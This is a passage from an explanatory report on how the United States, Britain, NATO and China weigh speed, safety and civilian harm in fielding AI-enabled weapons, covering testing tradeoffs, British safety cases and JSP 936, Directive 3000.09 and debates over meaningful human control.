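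The answer changes in peacetime. If there is a 5 percent chance of war during the three months, waiting leads to at most 3 deaths on average. The fault also does no harm without a war, but it stays in the stockpile, so if there is an even chance of war at some point in the drone's service life, fixing it saves 270 lives on average. Waiting is then worthwhile even if the chance of finding the fault is only a little over 1 percent. Hegseth told officials to approach risk tradeoffs "as if we were at war", which in peacetime means counting as many deaths from delay as there would be in wartime.

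The army could also issue the drones in peacetime and keep testing them. This would improve readiness, because the army would have the drones if war broke out, and safety, because it could correct any faults the tests revealed. But the department would have to keep paying for tests after the drones reached the troops.

The calculation also assumes that the drone works. If it doesn't, fielding it early saves none of the 20 soldiers a month. That is a real possibility, given how few systems the Pentagon's testing office found fully effective in fiscal 2025. And if the program is late because a factory is late, skipping tests saves no time.

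The case for speed is strongest when troops can find and fix errors quickly. Hegseth's plan is to give operators AI, gather their feedback within days and update the systems continually. If the army in the example notices the fault after a tenth of the flights and corrects it at once, the fault causes 54 deaths. Waiting three months would lose 60 lives, so it would then be a mistake even if testing were certain to find the fault.

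But operators notice some errors more readily than others. A soldier whose drone misses an enemy truck soon knows, because the truck is still there. If the drone destroys a delivery van several miles away, its operator may report a successful strike, and the drone that could have recorded the mistake no longer exists. Operators' feedback will therefore tend to correct missed engagements faster than strikes on the wrong targets, unless somebody investigates what the drones have hit. The memo calls for operators' feedback but not for such investigations.

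### Are the standards weaker than before?

Nine months before Hegseth's memo, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West argued in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that talk of an AI arms race was leading the military to accept risks from AI that it would not accept from older safety-critical technology. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group that is often critical of the AI industry.

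They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped develop modern risk analysis during the Cold War. Starr held that in a democracy, technical experts estimate a risk and society decides how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. The limits on accidental nuclear detonation that the Pentagon set in 1968 support their point, because officials adopted strict numbers during an arms race.

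Military AI has no agreed limit of this kind. Khlaaf and West object that AI developers use general tests of ability instead, although a model's score on puzzles is little evidence of how well it would pick targets. They point out that aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against requirements for that aircraft, not for vehicles in general.

As an example of older practice, they give the *safety integrity levels* that engineers use to grade protective functions. A function at level 1, the lowest, fails 1 to 10 percent of the times it is needed. A level 4 function fails 0.001 to 0.01 percent of the time. If holding fire on a harmless vehicle counts as a protective function, setting A, which fails 5 percent of the time, is at level 1, and setting B, which fails 0.5 percent of the time, is at level 2. At the highest failure rate allowed for level 4, a drone would attack one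 in 10,000 of the harmless vehicles it encountered.

A limit on expected civilian deaths is only as reliable as the estimate of how many civilians are present. Khlaaf and West cite press reports of an Israeli algorithm that used cell phone data to estimate how many civilians were near a target. It did not account for phones that were switched off or children who had none, so even a strict limit would give those children little protection.

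They also think haste could weaken the armed forces, because commercial AI models give an enemy new ways to attack, such as tampering with the training data or the supply chain. If so, some of the harm from moving too fast is military, and it counts against haste just as wrong engagements do.

Khlaaf and West's case that standards have fallen is weaker. They say the department's system safety standard defines thresholds for acceptable risk, but it never set a fixed limit that AI could exceed. Its main safeguard is formal risk acceptance, which fast deployment and waivers could still weaken. They also blame technologists for taking over decisions about acceptable risk, but it was Defense Secretary Hegseth, who answers to an elected president, who ranked speed above alignment in January 2026. Their complaint about the lack of public deliberation still has merit, because Hegseth gave no figure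 that the public could debate.

Someone who favors faster fielding could reply that an AI drone only has to do better than the people and weapons it replaces. A town can wait a year for a new nuclear reactor, but an army under attack will fight with whatever it has. If the alternative to the drone is artillery aimed by an exhausted soldier, insisting on level 4 could leave civilians under less accurate fire.

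Khlaaf and West reject human performance as a benchmark, partly because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. That is a good reason not to rely on averages alone, since drones with identical software may all make the same mistake, while human gunners make different ones. But a commander who must choose between the drone and the artillery still needs to know which is likely to kill fewer civilians. That comparison requires a rate of wrong engagements for each, and a contract that specifies only detection does not require anyone to measure the drone's.

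## How do Britain, NATO and China set the balance?

Britain's written policy addresses harm to civilians more explicitly than the American testing and safety rules do. The Ministry of Defence (MOD) asks for a written argument that a system is safe, and its AI projects must also assess their effects on everyone affected, including the people they target. NATO's principles are close to the American ones, but it has been slow to develop a way to check that they are followed. In its public papers, China calls for reliable weapons under human control, but outsiders know very little about how it tests them.

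### The British safety case

In 1988 an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. The public inquiry led Britain's offshore industry to adopt *safety cases*, according to *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022). The armed forces use them too. The MOD's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. A safety case for a drone on empty desert roads therefore doesn't cover the same drone in a town.

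The contractor who writes the case must draw on several kinds of evidence, so that one mistaken test cannot invalidate the whole argument. The contractor's engineering work must also be able to find *counter-evidence*, meaning evidence that suggests the system does not meet its safety requirements. A single flight in which the attack drone's tracker jumped to another vehicle could be counter-evidence.

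Here is a short, invented safety case for that tracker after jamming has cut the control link.

| | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | On rural roads in daylight, the drone is safe enough because it attacks the wrong vehicle on fewer than one flight in 10,000 | The two supporting claims |
| First supporting claim | The tracker switches to the wrong vehicle on fewer than one flight in 1,000 | 2,302 varied test runs on a reusable aircraft, with no switch |
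| Second supporting claim | When the tracker does switch, a separate monitor breaks off the attack at least nine times in ten | 22 staged switches, all of which the monitor caught, and an analysis of its code |

Testers would need 23,025 flights without an error to show the top claim directly. The argument requires 2,324 trials, but it can fail in more ways. Testers have 90 percent confidence in each supporting claim, so they can be only about 80 percent confident that both are true. The staged switches must also resemble real ones. If testers stage them with buses, but the tracker's real mistakes involve two nearly identical trucks, the monitor might catch every staged switch and miss most of the real ones. Writing the argument down lets a reviewer find that weakness.

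The case covers only harm, so a drone that broke off every attack would satisfy it. But the same method can also cover mission success. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), an American proposal, organizes all the evidence about a defense AI system around explicit claims. A program could use it to add a claim about hitting enemy trucks to the claim about sparing other vehicles.

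### When is a risk low enough?

British employers must reduce risks so far as is reasonably practicable. The MOD expresses this duty as making each risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. *ALARP in a Military Equipment Capability Context* (2013), a leaflet from the ministry's procurement organization, DE&S, explains the test. Officials must adopt a safety measure unless the money, time and trouble it takes are grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The greater the risk, the greater the disproportion must be before they can refuse the measure. According to the leaflet, the courts have not settled what counts as grossly disproportionate.

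The earlier proposal to make the drone break off whenever its match with the marked truck weakens cut the expected mistakes across 30,000 flights from 6 to 0.6. If each mistake kills two people, the change saves about 11 lives. If officials value each life at £2 million, the benefit is about £22 million, so an ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the change if it cost £40 million. The British rule would probably still require it, since a cost of less than twice the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate.

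The change also makes the drone abandon 3,000 good attacks. The American risk matrix leaves these out, but in Britain they can count, because MOD training slides (2019) include "the loss of defence capability" in the cost of reducing a risk. Mission success can therefore be a reason in Britain to stop making a system safer. If the army could make up the lost attacks by buying about 3,300 more drones, the cost would be the price of those drones. If it couldn't, and soldiers would die because the trucks survived, officials would have a better argument for refusing the change. The 2023 standard's definition of ALARP mentions only trouble, time and money, so it is less clear how much weight lost capability should have now.

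Under the 2023 standard, officials must reduce an intolerable risk whatever the cost. DE&S suggests setting the loosest risk limit for trained personnel who work directly with the equipment, a stricter one for other staff, and the strictest for the public. In exceptional circumstances, commanders may exceed the ALARP limit for very short periods to meet an immediate operational need.

### Who must be protected, and who signs

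The British safety standard protects people, including the ministry's employees and the general public. It covers reliability and effectiveness only where they affect the risk to life. Like its American counterpart, the standard counts only unintended harm as an accident, so it is just as unclear whether civilian deaths that a commander foresees count. The ministry also aims to match British safety outcomes when it operates abroad, where reasonably practicable, but it is unclear whether "the general public" includes people who live beside an enemy truck.

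The contractor can write the safety case but can't accept the risk. Only an "accountable person", someone with the power to make executive decisions about safety, can judge that a risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). One such person is responsible for the purchase, and those who later operate the system assess it again for their own setting. MOD guidance (2024) provides for referring risks to senior commanders or ministers, and covers trials as well as operations.

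Under the American standard, MIL-STD-882E, the official who accepts a risk also decides how much risk is acceptable. A British official must be able to show that the cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

### What JSP 936 requires

The MOD's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, requires an AI project to identify everyone the system affects. Its examples are military personnel, civilians and "targets of military action". The project must then assess the effect on each group and make sure that the benefits outweigh any harm.

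JSP 936 also distinguishes harmful effects from the effects a weapon is meant to have. Unlike civilian definitions of safe AI, it therefore makes an exception for harm to intended targets.

Engineers must define the conditions in which the AI will work, test it across them, and show that it behaves safely outside them. A separate team verifies the model with data that the developers did not use. The project must keep monitoring performance after fielding. If a system behaves outside acceptable bounds, including ethical ones, its users must withdraw it until officials at the right level have reviewed it. If too much uncertainty remains, the ministry must not use AI.

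Each use of AI gets an ethical risk rating, which combines impact and likelihood and determines who must approve it.

| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent under secretary, a top civil servant, or exceptionally a minister |
| Major | A defense-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The service or other organization that runs the project |

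The rating is based on the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. A team that is too optimistic about its drone's break-off monitor could therefore give the drone a lower rating and send it to a less senior official.

JSP 936 mostly treats effectiveness and ethics as compatible, arguing that responsible development will produce more robust, reliable and effective systems. That is right when a better camera reduces both missed trucks and attacks on buses, but it doesn't help an official choose between two settings of the same camera when one results in fewer missed trucks and the other in fewer attacks on buses. MOD policy acknowledges that ethical risks may require trade-offs with operational effectiveness. It makes a "responsible AI senior officer" in each organization answerable for ensuring that staff identify and manage the risks of such trade-offs. It doesn't cap wrong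 engagements or specify how many missed targets are acceptable to prevent one.

Where AI replaces people or older technology, a team may argue that the AI is no riskier than what it replaces. Khlaaf and West reject this kind of comparison.

### How far British practice has got

Much of this is still only planned. The directive's cover note describes it as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the tools needed to meet it were still in development. A year later, the MOD's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) described the work as at a "formative stage" and named a shortage of qualified staff as the biggest problem. The responsible officers do not test or certify systems themselves. The report covers the ministry's organization, so it does not give error rates for any weapon or count the people harmed.

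Outside analysts have found similar gaps. PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* summarizes a June 2026 paper by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow that identifies eight areas of difficulty, including whether the evidence and arguments are adequate. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* points out that contracts do not yet spell out the duty to monitor a fielded model.

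Like Hegseth, British leaders now feel pressure to move quickly. In the MOD's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), a letter of June 10, they wrote that Britain must adopt AI faster than its adversaries, and announced a task force whose work includes swarms of uncrewed systems. They also promised to develop the ministry's legal and ethical framework for AI, and to explore with Britain's AI Security Institute ways to evaluate any model rapidly. Unlike Hegseth's January memo, the letter does not set up a board to waive requirements. JSP 936 was due for review by November 2026, two years after publication.

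### NATO's principles

NATO's defense ministers adopted six principles of responsible use in October 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. All but lawfulness closely follow the five principles that the Pentagon adopted in 2020. NATO's principles set no numerical limit on harm.

A year later, ministers agreed to create a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board. The board first met in February 2023 and began work on a certification standard, which it hoped to finish that year. In November 2024, JSP 936 still described the standard as under development. NATO also revised its AI strategy in 2024 and called for a network of testing facilities across the alliance.

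NATO's members buy and test most of their own weapons, so without a common standard each member largely judges its own compliance. A buyer can add its own check, as Britain does in JSP 936, which requires the responsible officer to be satisfied that foreign AI meets British policy before British forces use it. If Britain bought the American drone, a good score in the Pentagon's competition would not be enough to meet that requirement.

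### China's stated position

China set out its position on regulating military AI in a paper submitted to a United Nations arms conference in December 2021. In it, China urges countries to make the technology more secure, reliable and controllable, to keep weapons under human control, and to make sure that people can suspend them at any time. It also calls on countries to follow the law of war and try to reduce collateral casualties. The paper therefore covers both mission success and harm avoidance, but it is a diplomatic appeal to all countries and doesn't set an acceptable error rate for the Chinese military or specify who must sign off.

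In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles and found that Chinese military writers worry about poor data, vulnerable networks and whether AI is trustworthy enough for war. These are opinions, not orders, but they suggest that some Chinese officers want much the same assurance as American commanders. Control also has a political purpose in China, where the armed forces answer to the Communist Party, and a weapon that always obeys would satisfy the Party and its commanders whether or not it spared civilians.

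Chinese regulations that took effect in February 2022 provide for a formal process of performance tests, then operational tests, then assessment in service. But China publishes nothing like the annual reports of the Pentagon's testing office. This secrecy doesn't show that the tests are lax, but it means outsiders can't tell how China's AI weapons perform or whether testers count wrong engagements.

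### The same questions for all four

| | United States | Britain | NATO | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose harm counts in written policy? | Mostly troops and equipment in safety and testing rules; civilians mainly through the law of war | Staff and the public in safety rules; civilians and targets too in AI rules | Mostly for members to decide, within the law | The 2021 paper mentions collateral casualties |
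| Who accepts the risk? | A named official, more senior for higher risks | An accountable person; top officials or ministers for the gravest AI risks | Each member | Not public |
| Can an independent body stop fielding? | The testing office can criticize a weapon but not veto it | A safety regulator inside the ministry can prohibit unsafe activities | No | None known |
| What is public about practice? | Test results for many systems, few of them about AI | Progress reports without error rates | Little beyond work on a standard | Almost nothing |

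Britain's regulator, the Defence Safety Authority, comes closest to an independent check. The MOD describes it as an independent authority under a charter from the defense secretary. Its munitions code, *Safety Risk Management* (2026), draws on the same risk process as the 2023 standard. That process suits hazards such as a warhead exploding in a soldier's hands. It is much less clear that the regulator would ground a drone for attacking civilian vehicles abroad too often, and JSP 936 gives no body outside the ministry the power to do so.

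## What is human control of weapons meant to secure?

People want human control of weapons for two purposes. Commanders want a weapon to do what they intend. Lawyers, diplomats and campaigners also want a person to be able to prevent unlawful or needless harm. When a jammed drone turns toward a school bus, stopping it serves both purposes, because the commander never meant to attack a bus. But a drone that obeys an order to bomb a hospital full of patients is doing what the commander intended, so protecting the patients requires someone to question the order.

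China's 2021 paper on military AI calls for human control, as do many other governments and most campaigners. American policy requires human "judgment" instead.

### How Directive 3000.09 sorts weapons

The American rules are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It classifies weapons by what the operator does, regardless of how advanced the technology is. Once someone activates an *autonomous* weapon, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

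The self-steering attack drone is semi-autonomous because its operator marks the truck. If the operator told it to find and attack any enemy truck, the same drone would be autonomous. Under the directive, a particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not.

The same hardware can therefore fall into either category. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* cites Anduril's Altius drones, which can recognize and track targets and coordinate attacks by themselves. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still decides whether to engage each target.

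In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defense official said that under the directive a human operator has always been "in the loop". The directive does not require this. It defines weapons that need no operator after activation and explains how to get them approved. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) states that American policy does not prohibit them. The official may have been describing current practice, since there are no known reports, according to Just Security, that American forces have deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon.

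### Judgment and intent

The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this means people are involved more broadly in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not that they control it manually. The service also quotes a 2018 American paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level differs between weapons, between kinds of warfare and even between functions of the same weapon.

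The directive's flexibility is reasonable. For a naval gun that shoots down missiles, the important judgment may be whether to switch it on, while for a drone over a town it may be whether to attack each vehicle. But the directive sets no minimum, so an official can't measure how far a weapon falls short.

The directive is more exact about what should not happen. It defines an *unintended engagement* as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. This includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement (orders on when troops may use force) and the commander's intent allow. Attacking a bus that the drone misidentified as a truck would count, as would hitting the intended truck but killing more people nearby than the law permits. This definition covers harm to civilians more clearly than the department's AI testing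 manual does.

It is weaker when the commander's own information is wrong. If intelligence officers list a school as a barracks and a commander orders an attack on it, a drone that destroys the school has hit the intended target. A broad reading of the words about collateral damage might cover the children, but the mistake was the choice of target, and a weapon that carried out orders more reliably would not have prevented it. NOTUS mentions a real case of this kind, an American strike this year on an Iranian girls' school that outdated data had reportedly labeled a military facility.

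The directive also requires designers to minimize the probability and consequences of failures. Here, "minimize" means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives. It "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets", so a drone that never attacks can't satisfy the policy. The directive doesn't define an acceptable level, but it directs the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee the development of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Those thresholds could include a cap on wrong engagements.

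### Finish, stop or ask

Under the directive, a weapon must complete its attack within a time and area consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions. If it can't, it must stop the attack or get further input from the operator.

A limit on how long a weapon can search for targets helps the commander because, an hour after launch, friendly troops may have moved into the area, or the commander may need the bridge that enemy trucks are crossing. The limit also protects people who are not targets by reducing how many of them the weapon encounters. Suppose a drone searching a road for enemy trucks sees one harmless vehicle a minute and mistakes 0.5 percent of harmless vehicles for enemy trucks. It has about a 5 percent chance of making at least one mistake in ten minutes, and about a 45 percent chance in two hours. A shorter time limit greatly reduces this risk without better software,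 but it also gives the drone less time to find a truck.

A drone whose link is jammed can continue its attack as long as it stays within the limits the commander set before launch. If it can't finish within them, it has to break off, because it can't contact an operator. The rule therefore depends heavily on how tight those limits are.

### Testing and senior review

The directive requires realistic tests to show that a weapon will function as anticipated against an enemy who adapts. It requires new tests after later changes to the weapon, to confirm that critical safety features still work. Like the AI testing manual, the directive requires monitoring after fielding. In the directive, the purpose of this monitoring is to ensure that the weapon continues to avoid unintended engagements and resist outside interference.

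These duties apply whichever route a program takes through the buying process, and whether or not the Pentagon's testing office oversees it. Fast-track programs are formally bound by them too, but someone still has to do the tests.

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

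Before development, the officials must confirm that the design and the planned use account for "risks to non-targets, consistent with commander and operator intent". That clause serves both purposes but makes the protection of bystanders depend partly on the commander's intent. The checklist for the second review doesn't repeat the clause, but by then the officials must have a completed legal review and evidence that people can use the weapon in accordance with the law of war.

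| Requirement | How it serves the commander | How it protects people who are not targets |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | People decide how and when to use the weapon | They can consider harm when they decide |
| Few unintended engagements | The weapon spares friendly forces and wastes fewer attacks | Attacks on bystanders and excessive collateral damage count as failures |
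| Finish in time and area, or stop or ask | The attack still fits the plan | The weapon encounters fewer bystanders |
| Realistic testing | The weapon works against an adaptive enemy | Testers check that safety features survive changes |
| Senior review | Officials check plans and tests for reliability and effectiveness | Officials check the risk to non-targets and the legal review |

Weapons exempt from senior review include semi-autonomous weapons and supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking incoming objects. The drone sent to attack the marked truck is therefore exempt, even though its tracker may switch to another vehicle after jamming. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defense authorization law for fiscal 2026 requires the department to tell Congress about such waivers.

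### Meaningful human control

The British nonprofit Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks". In a memo to diplomats, *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), the group noted that Britain had already promised to keep weapons under human control, and asked governments to explain what such control involves. Having a person in the loop does not guarantee meaningful control, because that person could press a fire button every time a light came on, knowing nothing else.

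The memo uses an older weapon, the sensor-fused munition, to show how control can work without someone pressing a button for each target. These munitions search a set area and strike the first object that matches a pattern, such as the heat of an armored vehicle's engine. A tractor or a school bus might also match. The commander controls the weapon by choosing where and when to launch it. If the area is small and the search is short, the commander can be expected to know what else is there.

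Article 36 (2016) later proposed four elements of control:

- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent to its users.
- The user has accurate information about the outcome sought, the weapon and the place where it will operate.
- A person makes a timely judgment and can intervene in time.
- People are accountable, including those who produce and maintain the technology.

Campaigners and commanders agree more about the purpose of human control than their wording suggests. The campaign group Article 36 describes control as a way to achieve the commander's intent, including the wish to avoid certain consequences. It also defines reliability to include failing without causing the outcomes people want to avoid, which safety engineers would call fail-safe.

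Article 36 also argues that the legal duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution fall on the people who plan or decide on an attack. A machine can follow a program based on these rules, but it has no legal duties of its own. Article 36 concludes that people must make a legal judgment about each attack, so a weapon may not go from one attack to the next without a new judgment.

The danger is that armies will stretch the meaning of "attack". Suppose a commander treats a week of drone strikes across a province as one attack, expecting to destroy 100 trucks and kill ten civilians. The total might look proportionate even if eight of those civilians die in a strike on a single empty truck. That strike would be much harder to justify if the commander had to judge each one separately.

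Article 36 accepts that one attack can include several strikes on several objects, and it sets no maximum size or duration for an attack. The argument therefore supports smaller units of decision but does not establish how small they must be.

Some campaigners also want human control to protect human dignity. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), by Human Rights Watch and coauthors at Harvard, defines meaningful human control as control over selecting and engaging targets. It argues that requiring such control would help enforce the law, promote accountability and protect the dignity of human life. Better software can't meet the objection from dignity, because someone who thinks a machine should never decide to kill a person will object even to an autonomous drone that makes no mistakes.

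### The Red Cross's limits

In a March 2026 paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross translated the idea of human control into rules that officials could check. It called for a treaty banning autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and those that target people directly. The treaty would limit the targets of all other autonomous weapons, how long they operate, the area they cover and the scale of their use. People would have to supervise these weapons effectively and be able to intervene and switch them off in time. Armies could use them only where no civilians or civilian objects are present.

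An earlier ICRC position, which a journal reprinted in 2022, suggests limiting targets to objects that are military by their nature. Tanks would qualify, but ordinary trucks probably wouldn't, since farmers also drive them. If so, an autonomous drone that looks for enemy trucks would be illegal however good its camera was.

The limits on time and area resemble the directive's rule to finish, stop or ask. They differ mainly in who sets them, since the directive refers to the commander's intentions, while a treaty would impose limits that a commander could not relax.

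These proposals also borrow from civilian safety. The ICRC (2019) pointed out that standards for industrial robots, autopilots and self-driving cars contain strict requirements for supervision, shutdown, predictability and operating conditions. The comparison works best for protecting bystanders. Unlike an autopilot, a military drone faces an enemy who would trigger its shutdown at every opportunity if they learned how.

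### The American objection

The case for "judgment" over "control" is that control describes what an operator can do to a machine, while judgment describes what the operator considers before using force. Someone can control every function of a weapon and still approve each strike without thinking. A commander can exercise judgment in deciding to fire a homing missile at an enemy ship, even though nobody steers the missile after launch.

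A requirement for constant control could also rule out useful weapons. The Congressional Research Service quotes another American paper from 2018 that argues automated targeting can let weapons strike more accurately and with less risk to civilians. If so, insisting on manual control could sometimes increase harm. Whether greater accuracy does reduce the risk to civilians is a separate question, but the possibility is a good reason not to treat manual control as an end in itself.

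Critics also call "meaningful" vague. Article 36 replies, fairly, that "appropriate" is just as vague, and that either word needs a list of what people must know and be able to do. The American directive provides part of such a list in its rules on time, area, training and interfaces.

The two sides disagree less about practice than about vocabulary. Both accept that commanders can exercise some control in advance by limiting where and when a weapon operates. They disagree about whether there should be an international minimum binding on every government. In a 2023 passage that the ICRC quotes in a submission to the UN secretary-general, a UN expert group agreed that complying with the law of war requires control over autonomous weapons. That agreement does not settle how much control is enough.

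### Certifying the weapon

In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former Navy fighter pilot, proposes "meaningful human certification" as an alternative to meaningful human control. She would have people certify through rigorous testing that a system is good enough, instead of relying on an operator to catch its mistakes during an attack. People would still be responsible, but would exercise much of that responsibility before the battle, when they have time to examine the evidence.

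Certification can serve mission success or harm avoidance, depending on whether testers certify only a detection rate or also a limit on wrong engagements. If they certify a limit, they have far more evidence about harm than they would get from a rule that an operator must approve every target.

A certificate covers only the conditions of the test. It can't establish that today's target list is correct or that a wedding party hasn't just arrived next to the target. Someone close to the decision has to check these things, or the commander has to choose a time and place where they are unlikely to matter.

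### Five seconds to approve a target

These standards are easier to tell apart in a single case. In the invented area with 100 hostile vehicles and 1,000 others, the software at the more aggressive setting, A, flags 145 vehicles, of which 95 are hostile and 50 are not. Suppose the drones attack only after an operator approves each target, and the operator usually has five seconds to decide.

With five seconds for each decision, the operator notices 10 of the 50 mistakes and wrongly rejects two hostile vehicles. With a minute for each, the operator notices 40 mistakes and wrongly rejects five. These figures are invented too, and they ignore vehicles that escape while the operator is looking.

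| | No operator | Five seconds each | One minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 95 | 93 | 90 |
| Wrong engagements | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Share of harmless vehicles attacked | 5% | 4% | 1% |
| Time to review all 145 | None | About 12 minutes | About 2 hours 25 minutes |

A commander who cares only about destroying trucks has little reason to object to the five-second approvals, which result in two fewer hits. But the approvals are a poor safeguard for the people in the other vehicles, because they prevent only a fifth of the mistakes.

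It isn't clear whether the approvals amount to appropriate judgment under Directive 3000.09. A quick check may be enough if the commander has cleared civilians from the area and tested the software there, but is hard to defend otherwise. Still, the operator has formally selected each target, so the department could classify the drones as semi-autonomous and exempt them from senior review. Without the operator, they would be autonomous and would need two rounds of approval from three officials. So a brief human check that catches few mistakes can let the drones avoid a more thorough review. The directive requires the operator to keep control over selecting targets, and an official could argue that approving by reflex doesn't qualify. But the directive sets no minimum time or amount of information that would settle the argument.

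Under Article 36's approach, how much time an operator needs depends on what the operator already knows. Someone who has spent 20 minutes watching a truck fire rockets may need only two seconds. But if the operator sees only a box around a vehicle, a minute of looking at it wouldn't help much, because the operator is still much like someone who presses a button when a light comes on. A rule requiring a minimum number of seconds wouldn't account for this difference in knowledge.

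The Red Cross's limits depend less on the operator. If armies used the drones only where there were no civilians, the drones would encounter almost none of the 1,000 harmless vehicles, which would remove most of the chances to attack the wrong target. The operator would still need a way to stop the attack if a bus appeared.

Certification would test the operator and the software together. At the less cautious setting, a limit of 1 percent on harmless vehicles attacked would exclude the drones with no operator and those with the five-second check, while those with the one-minute check would just meet it. The more cautious setting, B, would pass even with no operator, because it attacks only 0.5 percent of harmless vehicles. This is the best argument for Cummings's approach, because it shows that a better system may do less harm without an operator, whereas an operator who adds little can make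 a bad system look supervised.

But the result for B holds only where the vehicles and conditions resemble those in the test. An attentive operator may notice that every "truck" on the screen is carrying refugees, even if nobody thought to include refugees in the test. An army that has both a tested cap on wrong engagements and an operator with time to look has more grounds for confidence than it would with either alone.

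### The revision of the directive

The White House memorandum NSPM-11, signed on June 5, 2026, required the Pentagon to review and update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, according to Just Security. The deadline was September 3, but no revised text had been published by early December. A 2023 law requires the defense secretary to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any change, so they should learn of one even if it isn't made public.

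Just Security recommends clarifying the definition of a "specific target group". Suppose a swarm of drones is sent to attack a formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones search for the tanks one by one, they may no longer be semi-autonomous, because they may now be selecting targets themselves, and it is unclear whether the commander's original decision still covers their attacks. A time limit in the definition would help, since the longer the drones search, the less the commander's decision reflects what they will find.

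Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who worked on the directive's last revision, told NOTUS that he was not very worried about changes to it because he trusts the military to prioritize reliability. That is reassuring about whether weapons will obey commanders, but less so about the safety of bystanders, whom a reliable weapon can still harm. Horowitz also thinks Congress could make a difference by writing the central role of human decisions into law.

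### Targeting doctrine

The Pentagon has also revised its targeting doctrine, the guidance on how American forces choose and strike targets. According to Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026), Bloomberg reported in June, based on internal documents, that AI would have a larger role in future. A Chinese-language summary from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), says that people initiate actions under the current rules, but that the doctrine considers a possible move to systems in which AI initiates them under human control. It adds that the speed of future wars and rivals' progress in AI may require fully autonomous systems.

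The exact wording is uncertain because Sputnik was translating another outlet's report. If the account is right, though, "human control" would change from initiating strikes to supervising a machine that initiates them. The person would then need a reason to stop an attack rather than a reason to start one, and might have only seconds to find it.

### The Senate committee's proposal

On June 10 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the defense authorization bill for fiscal 2027. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds requirements that make it more specific. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and end an engagement. A fail-safe would have to allow manual control. The system would have to supply enough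 data for monitoring and record the data and logic it used to select targets.

The draft would also write the directive's senior review into law and set criteria for testing. It would create a repository of incidents, including system failures, unintended behavior and near misses, and forbid using AI to decide whether to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. But the committee largely endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the new technology.

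Supervision and termination serve both mission success and harm avoidance, since a commander also wants to recall a drone that has turned toward friendly troops. The records would help investigators find wrong engagements that operators never noticed. But a single-use drone has to transmit its record before it explodes, and an enemy jammer may prevent that. Jamming may also block a fail-safe that depends on manual control.

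The repository would hold more evidence of harm if officials recorded every attack on an unlawful target, including those in which the software worked as designed. "Unintended behavior" might not cover a drone that correctly followed a mistaken target list. The draft would also rely on the Pentagon's testing office to check these weapons, although the department has proposed cutting that office's budget.

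In June this was still a committee draft, which needed the agreement of the Senate and the House of Representatives and the president's signature to become law. It had some bipartisan support, since the committee's Republican majority accepted text based largely on a Democratic bill. NOTUS notes that the Senate bill still doesn't explain in detail what human judgment in planning attacks would involve.

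### The talks in Geneva

Governments came close to starting treaty negotiations in November 2026, when the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already has separate protocols for particular weapons, held its seventh review conference in Geneva. The convention has 128 states parties, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026), and they decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision.

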